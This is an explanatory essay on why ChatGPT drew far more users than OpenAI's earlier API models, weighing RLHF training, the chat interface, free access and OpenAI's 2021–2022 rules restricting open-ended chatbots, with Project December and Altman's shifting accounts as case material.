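Nobody can repeat the comparison through OpenAI's API. According to OpenAI, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 shut down on 4 January 2024, and the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo shut down in September 2024. The last version of gpt-3.5-turbo was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, and by November it was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. The record of retired models includes no chat model older than the March 2023 version.

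### Capability or behavior?

In the launch post, OpenAI illustrated the difference between ChatGPT and InstructGPT with a trick question. It asked both models to tell it about when Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT answered that Columbus came in 2015, was very excited to be there and enjoyed his time. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to pretend and described what might surprise him about the modern country. (It did not mention that there was no United States in his lifetime.)

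To give the better answer, a model has to have the date of Columbus's death, detect that it conflicts with the question, and tell the user. If InstructGPT lacked the date, ChatGPT's answer shows new knowledge. If InstructGPT would have given the right date when asked directly, the training changed how the model used knowledge it already had. Asking InstructGPT directly could test this, but OpenAI did not report doing so. OpenAI also chose the example itself and did not specify which InstructGPT model it had used.

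Behavior is the more likely explanation. Ouyang and colleagues had already seen InstructGPT go along with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. They suspected that the training data contained too few such questions, and thought that collecting more prompts designed to trip up the model could greatly reduce the problem. Such training teaches a model to challenge a false premise without teaching it new facts about Columbus or any other subject.

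Ratings of InstructGPT show how much such changes can matter. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Both models had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Labelers even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3. The smaller model almost certainly knew less than GPT-3, but it did what people asked.

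Careful prompting made up some of the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before users' requests that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team used the best result. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, down from 85% without the prompt. The formula that turns reward gaps into preferences, $\sigma(z)$, gives a gap of about 1.73 for 85% and 0.90 for 71%, so the prompt cut the reward gap by about half. Closing the rest required training, but the final fine-tuning run took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

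Standard benchmarks can miss improvements of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up about 18% of what API customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. So Schulman could be right about benchmarks even if ChatGPT was much better at most of what people wanted from it.

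A good prompt probably could not have produced all of this behavior. In another test, Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" when they were not certain of an answer. InstructGPT tended to withhold an answer when it might be wrong, but GPT-3 was worse at this even when given the instruction. Training had given InstructGPT an ability that this prompt could not produce in GPT-3. Schulman gave the same kind of reason why text-davinci-003 in a chat wrapper would have fallen short of ChatGPT, saying that it had a poorer sense of its own limitations.

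## What do staff think made ChatGPT succeed where the API had not?

OpenAI's staff mostly attributed ChatGPT's success to ease of use. People could talk to it in ordinary sentences, it was good at working out what they meant, and it was free. Altman also said that OpenAI had first tried to get outside developers to build a chatbot on the API, and that nobody quite did. He didn't mention that OpenAI's own rules in 2021 nearly banned the kind of chatbot he had in mind.

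### Altman's explanation

At first Altman had no explanation. When the journalist Connie Loizos interviewed him for the venture-capital newsletter StrictlyVC in January 2023 and asked why ChatGPT had surprised people so much, he said, "I genuinely don't know." The model had been in the API for "10 months or something" (about eight and a half, in fact), and he had expected someone else to build a chatbot with it. He firmly believed that people wanted to use these models through dialogue. OpenAI kept telling developers this, and when they "wouldn't quite do it", the company built a chatbot itself. He thought the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT should have been predictable and wanted to work out why he had misjudged it.

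In March 2023, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sam Altman which version of GPT would go down in history. Altman said that if he had to pick a moment, it would be ChatGPT. "It wasn't the underlying model that mattered," he said, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He credited its usability, "both the RLHF and the interface to it". He chose ChatGPT even though OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, that same week.

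By "the underlying model" he must have meant the base model, since RLHF changes the model too. He told Fridman that remarkably little human feedback makes a base model easier to use, so that people get what they want more often on the first try. Later in the conversation, though, he said that better alignment techniques also produce better capabilities, and that the division between the two is "much fuzzier than people think". His explanation therefore combines an interface that developers could have copied with RLHF, which was much harder for them to reproduce.

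### One request, two ways

In 2020 OpenAI described the API as a "text in, text out" interface. If a tenant with a broken boiler typed only "Write to my landlord about the boiler", GPT-3 might have continued with more items for a to-do list. To get a letter, she could paste in a couple of sample complaints, each under a heading, then type a heading for her own and let the model continue. Until November 2021, she also had to get through a waiting list before she could use the API (OpenAI, 2021).

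The instruction-following models made this much easier. By early 2022 she could type her request into the Playground and probably get a usable letter. If it was too polite, she had to add another instruction below the draft or paste the draft into a new prompt, then run the model again.

In ChatGPT she could just reply, "Firmer, and mention the baby." The software sent the model that message along with the earlier ones, including the letter. Training on conversations had also taught the model to treat such a reply as a request for a new draft.

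### The proposed causes

Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT inferred people's intent more readily, and that users could get to what they wanted by going back and forth. Leike emphasized that OpenAI had trained the model towards what people wanted from it. In 2024 Schulman added that labelers had a clearer idea of what a helpful assistant should do than of what made a good text completion. ChatGPT was also free and required no programming. Only some of these causes changed the model:

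| Proposed cause | What OpenAI changed | Could a developer have added it during most of 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Users can correct and refine an answer by replying | The interface, and the model through training on conversations | The interface, yes |
| The model infers better what people mean | The model | Partly, with careful prompts |
| Training towards the answers people want | The model | Probably not with GPT-3.5 |
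| Labelers know what a helpful assistant should do | The training data, and through it the model | Probably not with GPT-3.5 |
| Anyone can use it free, without programming | Access only | Yes, at the developer's expense and with OpenAI's approval |

The causes that changed the model are steps in one process. Chat gave the labelers a clearer task, and training on their ratings made the model better at inferring what people meant.

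A chat format alone would probably not have been enough. Schulman told Patel that Google had already published papers on two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, which were very good at conversation. But judging by the examples in the papers, he thought they were more for fun, with the model playing a character, and not practical enough to help him reorganize his code.

ChatGPT's free chat page was probably much of the reason it drew so many more users than the API, since the underlying models were similar. Schulman thought text-davinci-003, which was available only to API customers, would have come close to ChatGPT with a chat wrapper. OpenAI had counted tens of thousands of developers on its platform a year earlier, whereas ChatGPT had a million users in five days. The comparison is rough, however, because ChatGPT overshadowed text-davinci-003 almost at once, and nobody knows how text-davinci-003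 would have done by itself.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had a similar chat assistant before ChatGPT came out. It used the assistant for research without releasing it publicly, and attracted very little attention. An assistant can't become popular if hardly anyone can try it, so Anthropic's case shows only that access was necessary.

### What the API's rules allowed

A developer could in principle have put a free chat page on top of the API long before OpenAI did, but would have needed OpenAI's approval. In 2020 OpenAI required a review before any app went live, and one of the questions was how open-ended the app was. OpenAI considered apps that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt "especially susceptible to misuse", and its suggested safeguards included limits on topics.

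By 2021 OpenAI had specific rules for chatbots. *Is it allowed if I use the API*, an entry on its developer forum, rules out "an open-ended Conversational AI" because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it, or take it into high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice.

In *Safety guidance*, a thread on the same forum, a developer asked about an open-ended chatbot called Raven. Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that "today open-ended chatbots are a disallowed use case".

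Other developers in the thread questioned whether this was a complete ban. They quoted documentation in which OpenAI said it occasionally approved chatbots for social conversation, if the developer could reliably keep them to a fixed set of topics. Friendship bots with open-ended topics had to clear the same "very high bar", and OpenAI banned flirtatious or romantic ones outright. So developers could get a chatbot approved, but their best chance was to restrict what it could talk about.

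These exchanges probably took place before 15 November 2021, because the developers refer to "use case guidelines", a document that OpenAI renamed that day, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026).

OpenAI approved narrower apps more readily. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a developer handbook from August 2021, shows readers how to build an app that answers questions from a file they supply. OpenAI's guidelines classed such an app as "Almost-always approvable".

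A forum reply in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* said chatbots needed "a clear business or user-value purpose". The developer who started the thread complained that rule changes had blocked an app halfway through development. Another participant gave an example of why OpenAI might worry. Their team had built a general-knowledge chatbot on GPT-3 without content filters. It was good at suggesting places to visit in Hawaii, but when asked whether it was racist to use certain racist words, it said no.

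OpenAI loosened the approval process shortly before ChatGPT came out. According to the changelog, from 25 October 2022 developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for approval, and from 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT's release, they no longer had to register their apps. The changelog has no entries about chatbots, so it is unclear when the restriction on open-ended ones ended.

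Developers welcomed the October change because approval had involved long delays. But in the thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer worried about spending months on an app and learning only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. This was a particular risk for anyone building a general chatbot, a type of app OpenAI had been rejecting a year earlier.

### Project December

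At least one developer had built an open-ended chatbot anyway. In the summer of 2020, the game designer Jason Rohrer used a borrowed beta-testing login to connect GPT-3 to a chat page, which he put on his website as Project December. Visitors could choose from several ready-made characters or write their own, and one man created a character that imitated his dead fiancée. Rohrer told DevNews that the technology only completed text, and that his software used it to create a "back and forth conversation".

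When OpenAI found out, it told Rohrer to dilute the project to prevent misuse or shut it down, according to Futurism. On 1 September 2021, he posted that he had received a "death sentence" by email for Samantha, a friendly character he had modeled on the AI assistant in the film *Her*. NDTV reported that he refused to add an automated monitoring tool and lost his access. Ten days after that post, he urged everyone planning to use the API to stop.

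The Next Web (2021) took OpenAI's side in an opinion piece that called Project December a "silly little snake oil project". OpenAI had reasons to be careful. GPT-3 had not been trained with RLHF to refuse harmful requests, and a chatbot that imitates a dead partner obviously risks the kind of attachment that OpenAI warned about in its forum entry.

Even so, Rohrer had done roughly what Altman later said people wouldn't do. Altman's account could still be true, because he was talking about a model that reached the API in 2022, after Project December had lost its access, and he may have been encouraging narrower chatbots that the rules allowed. Project December was also closer to a companion than to an assistant and ran on a weaker model, so it is poor evidence that an outsider could have made ChatGPT.

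But Altman's account is incomplete. A developer who wanted to build a general assistant in 2021 risked being refused by OpenAI, and in early 2022 still had to pass a review. That gave developers a good reason not to build one, whether or not they saw the appeal of dialogue. OpenAI could approve its own chatbot and pay for everyone to use it.

### How the explanation changed

Altman gave a different account in March 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He said copywriting was the only use for which people had managed to build a real business on GPT-3. But developers also kept chatting with the model in the Playground about whatever interested them, and OpenAI took this as a sign that people wanted a chatbot. In 2023 he had described OpenAI pressing the idea of a chatbot on developers. Both accounts could be true, since the rules let developers chat with the model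 themselves and only barred them from releasing an open-ended chatbot without approval.

He also gave the model more credit. He said OpenAI had talked about building a chatbot even before it had an API, but "didn't think the model was good enough". By 2022 both the models and the company's RLHF had improved. This is hard to reconcile with his remark to Fridman that the underlying model wasn't what mattered, unless he meant that it had stopped mattering once it was good enough. But the model may have mattered even then, because he told Stratechery that ChatGPT would have been a far bigger viral event with GPT-4. He also said the weaker model helped by holding down demand while OpenAI struggled to keep its systems running.

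The interview supports the idea that the interface mattered in its own right. OpenAI had originally planned to launch its chatbot with GPT-4. Altman and others feared that releasing both at once would feel to the public almost like a machine passing the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a human in conversation. He wanted people to get used to the chat interface first, with GPT-3.5. He also said he had favored chat because young people mostly text.

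Some of these accounts may be hindsight. Altman recalled thinking in 2022 that ChatGPT would do well, though not as well as it did. In January 2023 he had said he was confused by the reaction. He also remembered making the final decision to launch, though Kim and Fedus had credited that decision to Schulman.

Altman has become harsher about the model over time. He told Stratechery that it "could barely be coherent", and in a November 2026 post on the launch's fourth anniversary, he used the phrase "bumbling preview".

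Schulman has since gone further than Altman's idea that the pieces were already there. He said that, with hindsight, a small team could have reached GPT-3.5's level years earlier, in 2018 or 2019. If so, people lacked the knowledge of how to train such a model and what to train it for. But his claim depends heavily on hindsight. Schulman told Patel in 2024 that GPT-2, the company's 2019 model, had not fully convinced him that language models would revolutionize everything. He and his team switched to working on them only after GPT-3.

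By his account, the fine-tuning that made GPT-3.5 usable could still improve models much further after ChatGPT. Patel pointed out that the GPT-4 of 2024 scored about 100 points higher than the original on Elo, a rating system based on head-to-head comparisons. Under the standard Elo formula, a lead that size means winning about 64% of comparisons. Schulman said that most of the gain came from training after the base model was finished.

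In 2023 Altman picked ChatGPT as the moment to remember because it made a language model usable. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that AI's "iPhone moment" still had not come, although the technical pieces existed. He had described the months before ChatGPT in much the same way, saying that the parts were available but nobody had put them together.
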